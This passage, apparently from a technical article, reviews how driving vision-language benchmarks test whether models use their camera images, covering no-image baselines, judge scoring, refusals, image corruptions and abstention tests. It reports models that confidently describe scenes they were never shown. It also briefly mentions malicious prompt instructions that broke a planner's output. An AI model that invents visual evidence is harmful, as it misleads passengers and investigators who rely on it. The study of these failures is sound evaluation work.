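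Asking each question in both its original and negated forms makes a bias easier to see, since a model that says "yes" to both must get one wrong. Five of the six models scored between 36.6% and 52.2% on the negated weather questions, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.4%. Some of these errors may have little to do with vision, because a model can recognise rain and still misunderstand "not".

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired images instead of wordings. It used 60 pairs of very similar scenes and counted how often a model chose the right driving action in both. If success on one scene were independent of success on the other, this rate would be about the square of the model's accuracy on single scenes, so a model with 60% accuracy would get 36% of pairs right. Almost all the models scored below the rate expected from their accuracy. This can happen when two scenes look alike but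 need different actions, and the model gives the same answer to both. With only 60 pairs, though, some of the shortfalls may be due to chance.

### Scoring by word overlap

Many driving benchmarks score answers to open-ended questions with BLEU and ROUGE, which were developed for translation and summarisation. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in an answer also appear in a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come between them.

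Suppose the reference is "The ego vehicle is going straight. The ego vehicle is driving slowly." If a model writes the same two sentences but ends with "fast", its answer shares 11 of the 12 words and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.92, even though the speed is wrong. "It continues ahead at low speed" is correct but shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero.

DriveLM-Agent learned DriveLM's phrasing during training, and it scored 53.12 out of 100 on ROUGE-L for DriveBench's planning questions. GPT-4o, which writes longer answers in its own style, scored 6.54. With black frames, DriveLM-Agent still scored 46.83, about seven times GPT-4o's score with real images. But when GPT-3.5-turbo graded planning answers made with real images, GPT-4o scored higher, 75.75 to 68.71. Xie and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of training on a small driving dataset comes from learning the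 answer template.

### Scoring by a language model

A language model used as a judge can recognise a correct answer in different words, but it may also give points for a fluent explanation of something that isn't there. DriveBench's judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, received the tested model's answer, a reference answer and, for some questions, a short description of the object. It did not receive the image, so it could not check an explanation against the scene.

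Xie and colleagues gave the judge a rubric for each type of question. On multiple-choice perception questions, the right choice earns 50 points and the explanation can earn up to 50 more, including 15 for awareness of environmental conditions and 10 for clear reasoning and grammar. A wrong choice with an excellent explanation could therefore score 50. On open-ended perception questions, 30 of the 100 points are for clarity, brevity and grammar.

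The people who took the test chose an answer without explaining it. With clean images, they got 93.3% of the perception choices right, but the judge gave them only 47.67 points on average. InternVL2 8B got 23.5% right with black frames but received 52.46 points. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's scores may be unfair to people, so they also report accuracy.

InternVL2's judge score was lower with real images, at 46.60, even though its accuracy was 56.5%. Either the judge gave high marks to explanations of wrong choices, or it accepted answers that were counted as wrong in the accuracy figure. LLaVA-NeXT's results are also inconsistent. With black frames it got 34.5% of the choices right, which should have given it at least 17 points under the rubric, but it averaged 4.20. When two scoring methods disagree this much, the tester needs to read the replies.

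One planning question shows how a guess can score higher than an answer based on the image. The question was what to do about an object in the rear left view. With the image, Qwen2-VL 72B mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign, recommended stopping and received 43 points. Without the image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended slowing down or stopping, and received 77. The reference answer was to keep going at the same speed, so both recommendations were wrong, but the judge gave the guess 30 of the 40 points available for choosing the right action.

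The information given to the judge can also change the score considerably. In another example, GPT-4o advised slowing down or stopping for a truck, but the reference answer was again to keep the same speed. The judge gave GPT-4o 86 points when it had only the rubric, the reference and the answer. Adding the question lowered the score to 65, and adding a description of the object lowered it to 60. Even then, GPT-4o got half the points for its choice of action. Across a larger set of answers, Xie and colleagues found that scores varied more when the judge had more than the answer and the reference. Scores from studies with different judging prompts are therefore not comparable.

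Drive-P2D avoids part of the problem by having models write their reasoning and their final choice separately. It scores only the choice and analyses the reasoning for types of error. A tester who needs a judge for open-ended answers can check the judge by mixing in fluent answers known to be wrong and answers produced from black frames. If these get high marks, the judge is no use for detecting unsupported answers.

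### Counting refusals

Refusals may explain why some models scored below chance with black frames. Xie and colleagues give no refusal rates for DriveBench, but they appear to have marked refusals as wrong instead of leaving them out. Every accuracy on the 200 perception questions is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be if all 200 questions counted for every model.

Refusals seem to lower accuracy on this benchmark. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the type of image damage in the question, some models more often replied that they could not determine the answer. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by 19.62 percentage points on average.

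But a score below chance can have causes other than refusals. Dolphins got only 7.0% of the perception questions right with *clean* images, probably because many of its replies did not match any of the options. A bias towards an uncommon answer could also lower the score. If left and right turns each make up about a quarter of the answers, a model that always outputs "turn left" would score about 25%, close to the 23.5% that Qwen2-VL 72B and InternVL2 scored with black frames. Refusals are a plausible explanation for those two scores, but accuracy alone can't confirm it.

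Leaving refusals out of the score, as Gangisetty and colleagues did with unclear replies, can hide the difference between a model that declines and one that guesses. Suppose two models face 100 yes-or-no questions without images. Model A answers all of them and gets 50 right. Model B declines 80 and gets 10 of the remaining 20 right, so both models score 50% when refusals are left out.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
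|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, counting refusals as wrong | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy, leaving refusals out | 50% | 50% |
| Share of questions answered without evidence | 100% | 20% |

Model B is safer, but it appears worse by the first measure and no better by the second. A tester should report right answers, wrong answers, refusals and unreadable replies separately. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further and treats abstention as the correct response when the evidence is missing.

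Tests of abstention can contain text clues too. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) checked whether a simple classifier could tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones by their text alone. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. Guessing gives 50%. The classifier reached 100% on one part of an existing benchmark, MM-UPD, because the benchmark's designers had made questions unanswerable by removing options or using standard templates. A model could learn when to decline on such a test without checking the image.

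### Training a text-only baseline

A tester looking for clues by hand will miss some, so they should also train a model to find them. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model, which they call a "super-guesser", to answer chest X-ray questions without seeing the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. They built it from Qwen2.5-3B, which Alibaba released about nine months before the benchmark came out, so the base model had probably not already seen the questions. The training ran on a single small machine, so most testers could use the same method.

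For a driving benchmark, the text-only model should get everything the driving model gets, including camera names, coordinates and answer options, except the images. All the questions about one scene should go into either the training set or the test set, since otherwise the text-only model could learn facts about a street from one question and use them to answer another.

Many benchmarks have no training set. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes cross-validation for these. The tester divides the test questions into, say, five parts, trains a text-only model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been tested. The result shows how much of the benchmark a model could answer just by learning patterns in the text.

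The text-only baseline doesn't reveal everything a model can answer without images. On MMMU, a general benchmark of university-level questions, the cross-validated text-only model learned little, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. The researchers attribute this to knowledge GPT-4o acquired in training. A tester therefore needs both the text-only baseline and a no-image run of the model under test.

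*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), a study of questions about traffic videos, provides two measures for summarising the results. For questions with K options, they are

Blind Gap = accuracy without video − 1/K

Visual Gain = accuracy with video − accuracy without video

The same measures work for still images. On DriveBench's perception questions, GPT-4o has a Blind Gap of 26.2 points and a Visual Gain of −0.5. *WaymoQA* (2025), a driving benchmark with four options per question, gives a much better result. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 39.7% without visual input and 62.4% on the image questions with it, a Blind Gap of 14.7 points and a Visual Gain of 22.7. Training on WaymoQA raised its score to 40.5% without visual input and to 72.9% with images, so the training improved its use of the images far more than its guessing.

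WaymoQA also tested simple tricks, such as always choosing the same option or choosing the one that shares the most words with the question. These scored between 23.4% and 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from chance. Replacing the wrong options on a subset of questions raised accuracy before training from 62.7% to 75.0%, so the test's difficulty depends heavily on the wrong options. Training improved accuracy by about 8 points with either set of options, which suggests that the model had not just learned to recognise the original wrong ones.

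*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* also scores individual questions. For one model, its Visual Necessity Score is

V(q) = [P(correct answer with video) − P(correct answer without video)] / (1 − 1/K)

Suppose a question has three options and the right answer is "going ahead." If a model gives that answer a probability of 0.8 without the image and 0.95 with it, the score is 0.15 / 0.667, or about 0.22. If the right answer is "turn left" and the image raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.7, the score is 0.6 / 0.667, or about 0.90. The second question is much more useful for testing whether a model uses its cameras. Calculating the score requires the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

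Deleting every question that models can answer without images can also remove good questions. Asadi and colleagues removed every MedXpertQA-MM question that at least one of three models got right without the image, which left only 514 of 2,000. Some of the deleted questions were probably fine, because three models guessing independently among five options would produce at least one right answer on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488).

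In driving, deleting the questions that models can answer without the image could also reverse the original imbalance. If models guess "going ahead" whenever the image is missing, the filter removes most of the questions with that answer. The remaining answers are mainly turns, so a model could score well by never saying "going ahead". The tester would have to balance the answers again after filtering.

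### Are the benchmarks or the models at fault?

Given so many faults in the questions and the scoring, the no-image results may reflect problems with the benchmarks more than with the models. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a driving VLM, states that many reference answers in existing driving benchmarks can't be worked out from the visual input alone. On such questions, a model has to guess even when it has the picture, so removing the picture will make little difference. Xie and colleagues themselves attribute much of the models' apparent robustness to unbalanced data and poor scoring, and Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images. The WaymoQA results show that a model can gain a lot from images when the questions require them.

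This is a good defence against the claim that VLMs ignore their cameras. It works less well for DriveBench's perception questions. People did far better on these than any model when the images were clean, so the images probably contained evidence that the models failed to use. The unbalanced answers let LLaVA-1.5 score 50% by always saying "going ahead", but they did not force it to give that answer for cars that were visibly turning.

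The imbalance in the answer key explains why Qwen2-VL 72B earned points for answering "going ahead" when shown a black frame, but not why the model also described a scene it had no image of. A better benchmark would have given that reply a lower score, but the reply would still have misled a passenger or investigator who read it.

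## Testing a model with damaged images

A damaged image is harder to use in a test than a black one because it still contains some of the evidence. If a model gives the same answer after fog covers the road, it may have made out the road through the fog, or it may never have used the image. A score on damaged images alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Kinds of damage and how testers make them

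DriveBench has fifteen corruptions in five groups. Xie and colleagues made all of them by editing ordinary nuScenes images.

| Group | Corruptions | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | Brightness, darkness, fog, snow, rain | Scales the pixel values, adds sensor noise to dark images, or blends in haze, flakes or streaks |
| Objects on the lens | Water splash, lens obstacle | Overlays transparent droplets and blurs the result, or blurs an elliptical patch |
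| Sensor failure | Camera crash, lost frame, saturation | Blacks out a whole camera, blacks out random frames, or changes the strength of the colours |
| Motion | Motion blur, zoom blur | Smears the image along a line, or towards and away from a centre |
| Transmission | Bit error, colour quantisation, H.265 compression | Adds random errors to the data, cuts the number of colours, or compresses the video heavily |

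Two testers can mean different things by the same kind of damage. To make fog, Mammen and colleagues calculate each pixel of the new image as

I′ = (1 − α) × I + α × 255 × M

where I is the original brightness from 0 to 255, α is the opacity of the fog, and M is a smooth random pattern between 0 and 1. Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 50 and the road behind it 100. With α = 0.6 and M = 1, the car becomes 173 and the road 193. The difference between them shrinks from 50 to 20, so the car is still there but harder to pick out.

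The factor 1 − α is the same everywhere in the image, so a car 5 metres away loses as much contrast as one 100 metres away. Real fog hides distant objects first. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, use a formula that includes distance:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the clear image, A the brightness of the fog, β its density and d the distance. If β is 0.05 per metre, an object keeps 61% of its contrast at 10 metres and 8% at 50. The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which Guo and Song estimate from the pixel's height in the image. This works for the road surface but wrongly places the top of a nearby lorry far away.

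There is no common scale for the severity of image damage. Mammen and colleagues set severity by drawing α at random between 0.4 and 0.8 for each image. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses three fixed levels and averages the results. Guo and Song use five levels, and their simulated dirt covers 8% of the image at level 1, 34% at level 3 and 60% at level 5. Even when severity is given in pixels, its effect depends on image size. Mammen and colleagues blur over 15 to 34 pixels, which does more harm to a small image than to a large one.

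### How models and people did on DriveBench

Xie and colleagues averaged the judge's scores over all fifteen corruptions. GPT-4o's perception score fell from 35.37 on clean images to 35.25 on corrupted ones, its planning score from 75.75 to 75.36, and its behaviour score from 45.40 to 44.33. The perception scores of ten of the twelve models rose or fell by less than 1.3 points.

People's perception score fell from 47.67 on clean images to 38.32 on damaged ones, and their behaviour score fell from 69.51 to 54.09. Xie and colleagues tested people partly to check that the damage removes information a driver needs, and these results suggest that it does. With only 15 keyframes, the clean behaviour score has a standard error of about 12 points, so the 15-point drop in that score alone could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in both scores.

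Not every model's scores were steady. InternVL2's behaviour score fell by 13.8 points, almost as much as people's did, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by 8.7. Phi-3.5's rose by 11.2 points, which is hard to attribute to better vision.

An average over fifteen corruptions can also hide a serious weakness, such as poor performance at night. If fourteen of them have no effect and the fifteenth lowers the score by 30 points, the average falls by only 2. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on some of DriveBench's weather corruptions. The model's planning accuracy was 46.2% with clean images and 45.9% in rain, but 40.4% in the dark and 40.6% in snow.

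The judge's scores can also fail to reflect differences between individual replies. In one example from Xie and colleagues, some of the frames were black and the models were asked for the important objects in the scene. GPT-4o listed objects from the remaining frames, while LLaVA-NeXT included objects that were in none of them. The judge gave GPT-4o 60 points and LLaVA-NeXT 58.

### Telling robustness from inattention

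To interpret a score on damaged images, a tester needs the same model's scores with clean images and with none. The difference between those two is what the images contribute, and the score on damaged images shows how much of that contribution is left:

share kept = (damaged − no image) / (clean − no image)

The table applies this to four of the results from Xie and colleagues, using the judge's scores.

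| Model and task | Clean | Damaged | Black frames | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, perception | 35.37 | 35.25 | 36.48 | The images add nothing to the score, so damage has nothing to take away |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, perception | 30.13 | 26.92 | 17.70 | The images help, and about 74% of the help survives |
| InternVL2 8B, behaviour | 54.58 | 40.78 | 20.14 | The images help a lot, and about 60% of the help survives |
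| InternVL2 8B, prediction | 45.52 | 37.93 | 48.89 | Damaged images may be worse than none |

With the third column included, Qwen2-VL 72B looks more robust than GPT-4o, because its score depended on the images and mostly held up when they were damaged. The first two columns alone suggest the opposite. GPT-4o would have scored about the same with no images, so its steady score doesn't measure how well it copes with fog. As with the black frames, this doesn't prove that GPT-4o ignores images.

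The 74% for Qwen2-VL is a rough figure. It may be too high because many of the model's replies to black frames were probably refusals, which lowered its no-image score. If it had guessed instead and scored, say, 24 points, the share kept would be only 48%. The figure may also be too low for partial damage, because the average includes camera crashes and lost frames, which can leave the model with no image of the object. If those two corruptions always did this and lowered its score to 17.70, the other thirteen would average 28.3, less than two points below the clean score. A tester should report total loss of a camera separately from damage that leaves something to see.

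The last row is the strangest, but it rests on 61 prediction questions, so it may be chance. A damaged image can still be worse than none if the damage looks like evidence about the scene. In one example with motion blur, GPT-4o answered that the ego vehicle was steering slightly left and driving fast. This matched the reference answer and scored 100 points, but Xie and colleagues believe that the blur makes GPT-4o more likely to answer "driving fast". If they are right, GPT-4o would tend to give the same answer for a car moving slowly through traffic with a shaking camera.

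Results from newer models are also hard to interpret, because the same model can look robust on one test and fragile on another. Mammen and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 questions based on French driving theory tests. It scored 55.8% with clean images and between 53.8% and 56.4% with glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens. On 1,117 questions about nuScenes scenes, such as which objects are present and how many there are, its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5% under glare. The theory questions depend partly on knowing the rules of the road, which glare doesn't affect.

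DriveFusionQA-4B, the VLM trained for driving, scored slightly higher on the nuScenes questions with every kind of image damage, rising from 35.3% with undamaged images to as much as 37.7% with fog. Gains this small could be due to chance. Without a score with no images, there is no way to know whether the model sees well through fog or gets little from these images even when they are undamaged.

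Mammen and colleagues modelled their corruptions on the Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB), by Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026). According to Mammen and colleagues, USB applies twenty kinds of damage, covering light, weather, blocked views and unreliable sensors, to driving scenes that lack the orderly layout of most benchmarks. It scores a model's reasoning as well as its decision, which is useful because "slow down" may be good advice in fog even if the pedestrian given as the reason does not exist. As with DriveBench, models could still give plausible answers when the images were poor.

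### The same street in fog, rain and snow

A tester can also check whether individual answers change instead of looking at scores. Gangisetty and colleagues took clear daytime photographs and made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of each, for a total of 72 edited images. They asked the same yes-or-no questions about each original and its edited versions, and counted how often a model's answer changed.

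Moondream 2B changed its answer in 13.4% of pairs and PaliGemma 3B in 39.3%, with the other four models in between. On average, the models changed their answers more often for rain (33.0%) and fog (32.5%) than for snow (26.4%). The overall figures warrant some caution, because InternVL3's is 27.9%, lower than each of its rates for fog, rain and snow.

Gangisetty and colleagues treat a low rate of changed answers as a sign of weak grounding, which is plausible for Moondream. Its accuracy on real clear-weather scenes was only 36.6%, apparently because it kept recommending unnecessary precautions. But a high rate is not necessarily good. Fog should change the answer to "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" but not to "Is there a traffic light at the junction?" if the light is still visible. A model that answered by tossing a coin would change its answer in half of all pairs and rank as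 the most sensitive.

Suppose the right answer changes in 40 of 100 pairs, and two models answer every question about the clear images correctly. Model A changes 30 answers, all among those 40. Model B changes 40 answers without regard to the question, so only 16 are among those 40. B appears more sensitive, but A answers correctly for 90 of the edited images and B for only 52. The published results may show a mild form of this. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but got 66.7% of the weather questions right, while LLaVA-OneVision changed 32.6% of its answers and got 78.3% right.

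A tester should determine the correct answer for each edited image and count correct and incorrect changes in the model's answers separately. Including a harmless edit, such as a barely visible change in brightness, would also show how often the model changes its answer when it should not.

The editing method matters too. For fog and rain, Gangisetty and colleagues used physical models of how weather degrades an image. For snow, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which redraws the picture and may alter small details such as a distant pedestrian. Some of the changed answers in snow may therefore be correct for the altered image.

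### Damage and planned paths

A planned path is easier to score than a sentence, but ego history can keep the path steady even when the images are useless. Liao and colleagues tested seven planners on nuScenes scenes with six kinds of damage. Two of the planners, UniAD and VAD, use no language model. The table gives the percentage of some planners' paths that led to a collision, averaged over the three severity levels.

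| Planner | Language model | Clean | Dark | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| VAD | No | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| DriveVLM | Yes | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | Yes | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | Yes | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | Yes | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

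Liao and colleagues divide each planner's result on damaged images by its result on clean ones, and mainly for this reason they conclude that planners with a language model are more robust. By that measure, UniAD's collision rate under motion blur is about nine times its clean rate, while OpenEMMA's stays below its clean rate. But OpenEMMA had more collisions with clean images than UniAD had in fog or darkness, so a passenger would be better off with UniAD in those conditions, despite its worse ratio.

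OpenEMMA's performance may change little with damaged images because it makes so little use of its one camera image. It also receives five seconds of the vehicle's speed and steering history. Its average path error was 0.95 metres with clean images and between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under all six kinds of damage, although darkness and snow affect images very differently. Liao and colleagues attribute its flat collision rate to the already high rate with clean images. A test with black frames would help show how much the model uses the image, but they don't report one.

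Other sensors can have the same effect as ego history. In fog, the path error of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM rose from 0.43 to 0.62 metres. When the system also had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, the error rose only from 0.39 to 0.41 metres. The smaller increase reflects the value of the extra sensors rather than better use of the cameras. The darkness test reveals more about the cameras because Liao and colleagues left the lidar data unchanged in it. The full system's error still rose to 0.57 metres, so it must have relied on the images for part of its path.

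A planner that writes its path as text can also produce something unreadable, and the usual averages leave such outputs out. Liao and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

relative error = (error with damage / error with clean input) × (1 + unreadable outputs / all outputs)

The tests also included damaged text prompts, and there the penalty made a large difference. Malicious instructions made 2,916 of RoboDriveVLM's 5,689 outputs unreadable, but the average error of the rest was 0.40 metres, almost the same as usual. The penalty raises the relative error to 151%. This is still lenient, because the penalty can at most double the error, even for a planner that almost never produces a usable path.

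### Covering the hazard or something else

The tests above mostly damage the whole image or a random part of it, so their averages combine harmless damage, such as dirt over empty sky, with damage that could be fatal, such as the same dirt over a pedestrian. Guo and Song controlled where the damage fell. They selected 691 moments from nuScenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist close to the path that the human driver went on to take, at a median distance of 18.8 metres. They then placed simulated dirt or glare either over that road user in the front camera's image or on the far side of the same image, at the same height and severity. The image is equally damaged in both cases, so any difference between the results comes from hiding the hazard.

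Guo and Song tested three driving VLAs and counted a collision if the planned path overlapped with the road user's recorded position at the same time. With clean images, AutoVLA's paths collided in 16.1% of the scenes. This rose to 20.9% with dirt over the hazard but only to 16.9% with dirt elsewhere. The rate was 19.9% with glare over the hazard and 15.7% with glare elsewhere. AutoVLA's output varies slightly from run to run, so they ran the clean images twice, and the two rates differed by 0.1 percentage points.

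Dirt over the hazard caused collisions in 39 scenes that had been safe and removed collisions in 6 others. In 36 of the 39, AutoVLA planned to travel an average of 5.4 metres farther than it had with clean images. It apparently treated the covered part of the road as empty, whereas a careful driver who couldn't see what was ahead would slow down.

The other two VLAs behaved differently. Impromptu-VLA's planned paths over three seconds were only 17 centimetres longer when dirt covered the hazard than when it was elsewhere, and the model had no collisions in the 134 scenes it could use. Qwen-Drive shortened its path by about a metre when dirt covered the hazard, and its collision rate barely changed from the 2.4% it had with clean images. However, glare away from the hazard did raise Qwen-Drive's collision rate, by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points.

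Fog, which weakens the whole image without hiding any one part, raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 points in these scenes. Guo and Song present this as a second way of failing, but their later data make that doubtful. On 599 other scenes, which they had set aside to compare methods of repairing images, Qwen-Drive's rate was 5.2% both with and without fog. Dirt covering the hazard still raised the rate in those scenes, from 5.2% to 13.4% for Qwen-Drive and from about 20% to 26% for AutoVLA.

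Because these are open-loop results, the collision rates are useful for comparing conditions but don't predict how often a real car would crash.

Someone testing a model's answers could use the same design by asking what a cyclist is doing, then repeating the question with the cyclist covered and again with an equally large irrelevant patch covered instead. A model that uses the image should change or withdraw its answer when the cyclist is covered and keep it when the irrelevant patch is covered. If it describes the cyclist just as confidently in both cases, the answer probably comes from the language prior.

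### What edited single frames leave out

DriveBench gives models images from a single moment by default, so a fault lasting a tenth of a second looks the same as one lasting an hour. Real systems often receive several frames. When Guo and Song put severe glare over the hazard in all four of AutoVLA's frames, the collision rate was 20.9%. With the glare in only the latest frame, it was 16.6%, close to the clean rate. Single-frame tests may therefore exaggerate the danger of brief faults, and they are little help in judging how a model performs as dirt builds up over a long drive.

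Editing an image also leaves the traffic unchanged. Drivers slow down and leave larger gaps in real fog, but in an edited image they still drive as they did on a clear day, and the reference answers still describe that day. If the reference answer to a planning question is "keep going at the same speed", a model that recommends slowing down because of the fog can lose points even though its advice is good.

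Several recent tests use real bad weather instead. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) collects real photographs in seven categories, including sandstorms, which DriveBench lacks. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) uses 509 dashcam-style clips, some with snow and some with a hazardous event. Models recognised winter weather with 97% to 99% accuracy but detected accidents with only 51% to 79%, perhaps because snow affects the whole picture, while an accident may occupy a small part of it for a second or two.

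Results on ObsDriveBench, the benchmark from Yan and colleagues, show a similar gap. The benchmark contains more than 13,000 test questions about scenes recorded with a camera, lidar and radar, many of them in real rain, sleet, snow or fog. Some questions ask whether a given sensor can observe an object fully, partly or not at all. Others ask for a safe fallback action, the location of the risk, or whether a planned path is safe. GPT-5 chose the right fallback action 92.2% of the time but identified the risk only 53.3% of the time. Qwen3-VL 8B answered 99.5% of the fallback questions correctly but only 13.5% of those about what a sensor can observe.

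Yan and colleagues infer that models know they should be cautious without understanding what is dangerous. A simpler explanation is that the cautious answer to the fallback questions is usually right and easy to spot from its wording. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored between 93.6% and 94.7% on these questions with every combination of sensors it received, so answering them may require little sensor data. Yan and colleagues don't report a test with no sensor data.

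The test may also favor the models that helped write it. Yan and colleagues had three VLMs generate and refine the questions before people checked them. Two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL 32B, then scored highest on decisions among the models the team had not trained itself. The third, InternVL3 38B, did poorly, so helping to write the test did not guarantee a good score.

The main drawback of testing with real weather is that the same moment can't be filmed again in clear conditions. GPT-5 correctly judged what the sensors could observe 39.6% of the time in normal weather and 53.6% of the time in sleet. The sleet itself is unlikely to have helped. The sleet scenes contain different objects and probably a different mix of right answers, so the two percentages can't be compared the way results from a clean image and its edited copy can.

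Guo and Song got around this by adding artificial dirt to real night recordings, so they could compare matched images from difficult conditions. Over about a thousand night scenes, AutoVLA's collision rate was 4.4 percentage points higher when the dirt covered the hazard than when it was elsewhere. Qwen-Drive's was 9.0 points higher, even though Qwen-Drive planned shorter paths. They had fewer than 190 scenes with real rain, too few to detect a difference in collisions for either model.

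## Testing whether a model declines when evidence is missing

Fog that hides the road does less harm if the model detects the problem and declines to answer. Xie and colleagues used two experiments on DriveBench to test whether models that answer confidently about damaged images can detect the damage.

### Recognising damage and mentioning it

The first experiment compared each model's accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions with and without a mention of the damage, for instance asking about the important objects "in the snowy day". Mentioning the damage lowered GPT-4o's accuracy for fourteen of the fifteen corruptions, by 8 percentage points on average. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell much further, by 37 points when the question mentioned water on the lens. LLaVA-1.5 13B's accuracy changed by no more than 2.6 points, since the model answered "going ahead" regardless of the question's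 wording.

Refusals caused part of the fall. Xie and colleagues quote one reply in which a model, after being told of a camera crash, wrote that it was "not possible to accurately determine" how the object was moving. This reply counted as wrong, even though a crashed camera delivers a black frame and no better answer was possible.

The drop in accuracy doesn't match the amount of evidence lost. GPT-4o lost 8.7 points when the question mentioned brightness but only 3.8 when it mentioned an obstacle on the lens, even though an obstacle can hide an object completely. The model may have been reacting to the words more than to the picture. A tester could check this by mentioning fog in questions about clear images. If accuracy falls just as much, the caution comes from the text.

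In the second experiment, Xie and colleagues asked the models to identify the damage. They wrote 4,000 multiple-choice questions, including some about how many cameras had failed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the twelve models.

| Model | Weather and light | Objects on the lens | Sensor failure | Motion | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.20 | 29.25 | 44.25 | 34.25 | 36.83 |
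| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.60 | 15.50 | 24.08 | 79.75 | 15.50 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 76.70 | 37.50 | 22.83 | 57.00 | 35.83 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 59.80 | 45.50 | 52.25 | 58.25 | 44.83 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 21.20 | 21.25 | 9.00 | 22.25 | 17.50 |

Most models could often recognise bad weather but were much worse at recognising dirt on the lens or transmission errors. LLaVA-1.5 13B identified motion damage about 80% of the time, yet this ability had no effect on its answers about moving objects.

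Xie and colleagues conclude that models have some awareness of damage but acknowledge it only when the prompt mentions it. They support the claim about awareness with numbers, but they base the claim about acknowledgment on their reading of the replies and give no count of how often models mentioned damage unasked. In one of their own examples, GPT-4o does seem to have taken the darkness into account. The standard prompt also required a choice, so a model that chose an option without mentioning the fog was following instructions.

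### Building matched evidence pairs

A fairer test would include declining as an answer option and establish beforehand which questions call for it. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, introduces such a test, DriveAnswer, which has 20,151 questions about 802 nuScenes scenes. Each question forms a matched evidence pair, meaning the model answers it twice, once with the images needed to answer it and once without some of them. All the images are original, undamaged frames, and only the choice of cameras and moments changes, so a model can't succeed by looking for blur or fog.

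The construction starts from a scene graph, a network whose nodes are things such as cars and crossings and whose links are the relations between them. The graph is built from nuScenes' object labels, tracks and maps, and the tested models never receive it. The graphs average about 230 nodes and 2,600 links.

Next, the software picks a fact from the graph, for example, that a certain pedestrian is walking. The graph supplies the right answer. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, words the question without seeing that answer, and the researchers reject or rewrite any description that fits two objects or gives the answer away.

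They then list the evidence units, which are the separate things the images have to establish. For the walking pedestrian, the images must show who the question is about and must show the same person at different moments. In a given set of images, each unit is supported, partial, ambiguous or unavailable. With R(q) for the units that question q requires and c for the set of images, the rule is

sufficient(q, c) = 1 if every unit in R(q) is supported by c, and 0 otherwise

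If the result is 1, the model should give the answer from the graph. If it is 0, the evidence is insufficient and the model should abstain. The second half of each pair leaves out at least one required unit.

| Type of question | Number in the test set | What it asks | What the second half leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion state | 1,109 | Is this object moving or stationary? | Frames from other moments |
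| Spatial relation | 868 | Where is this object relative to another? | The view that shows the relation |
| Temporal relation | 438 | How does the relation between two objects change? | The frames that show the change |
| Cross-view recovery | 201 | Does another camera supply what this one misses? | The other camera |
| Map relation | 185 | How is this object placed relative to a lane, crossing or walkway? | The view that connects the two |
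| Driving decision | 161 | Should the vehicle proceed, slow or stop? | Frames from other moments |
| Temporal recovery | 29 | Does a nearby moment supply what this one misses? | The other moment |

Across the six scene-understanding types other than driving decisions, 60.3% of the image sets with missing evidence still show every object the question mentions. Nguyen and colleagues tested a rule that answers whenever those objects are visible and abstains otherwise. Even when given perfect information about visibility and the correct answers, the rule handled only 37.2% of pairs correctly. A stricter version reached 43.9%. A vehicle monitor that only checks whether the pedestrian is in view would therefore miss most of these cases.

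The labels seem mostly sound. A reviewer looked at 120 questions, 20 from each scene-understanding type, and agreed in 117 cases that the full set of images was sufficient and in 117 cases that the reduced set was not. In nine cases it was unclear which object the question referred to, so a good model could abstain even with the full set.

### Scoring the two answers together

In this hypothetical example, a pedestrian is walking, and a model is asked whether the pedestrian is moving. The first reply below is based on several frames and the second on only one.

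| With the evidence | Without it | How DriveAnswer scores the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Declines | Success |
| Moving | Moving | Correct answer, then an unsupported commitment |
| Stationary | Declines | Wrong answer, then a correct abstention |
| Declines | Declines | Unnecessary abstention, then a correct one |

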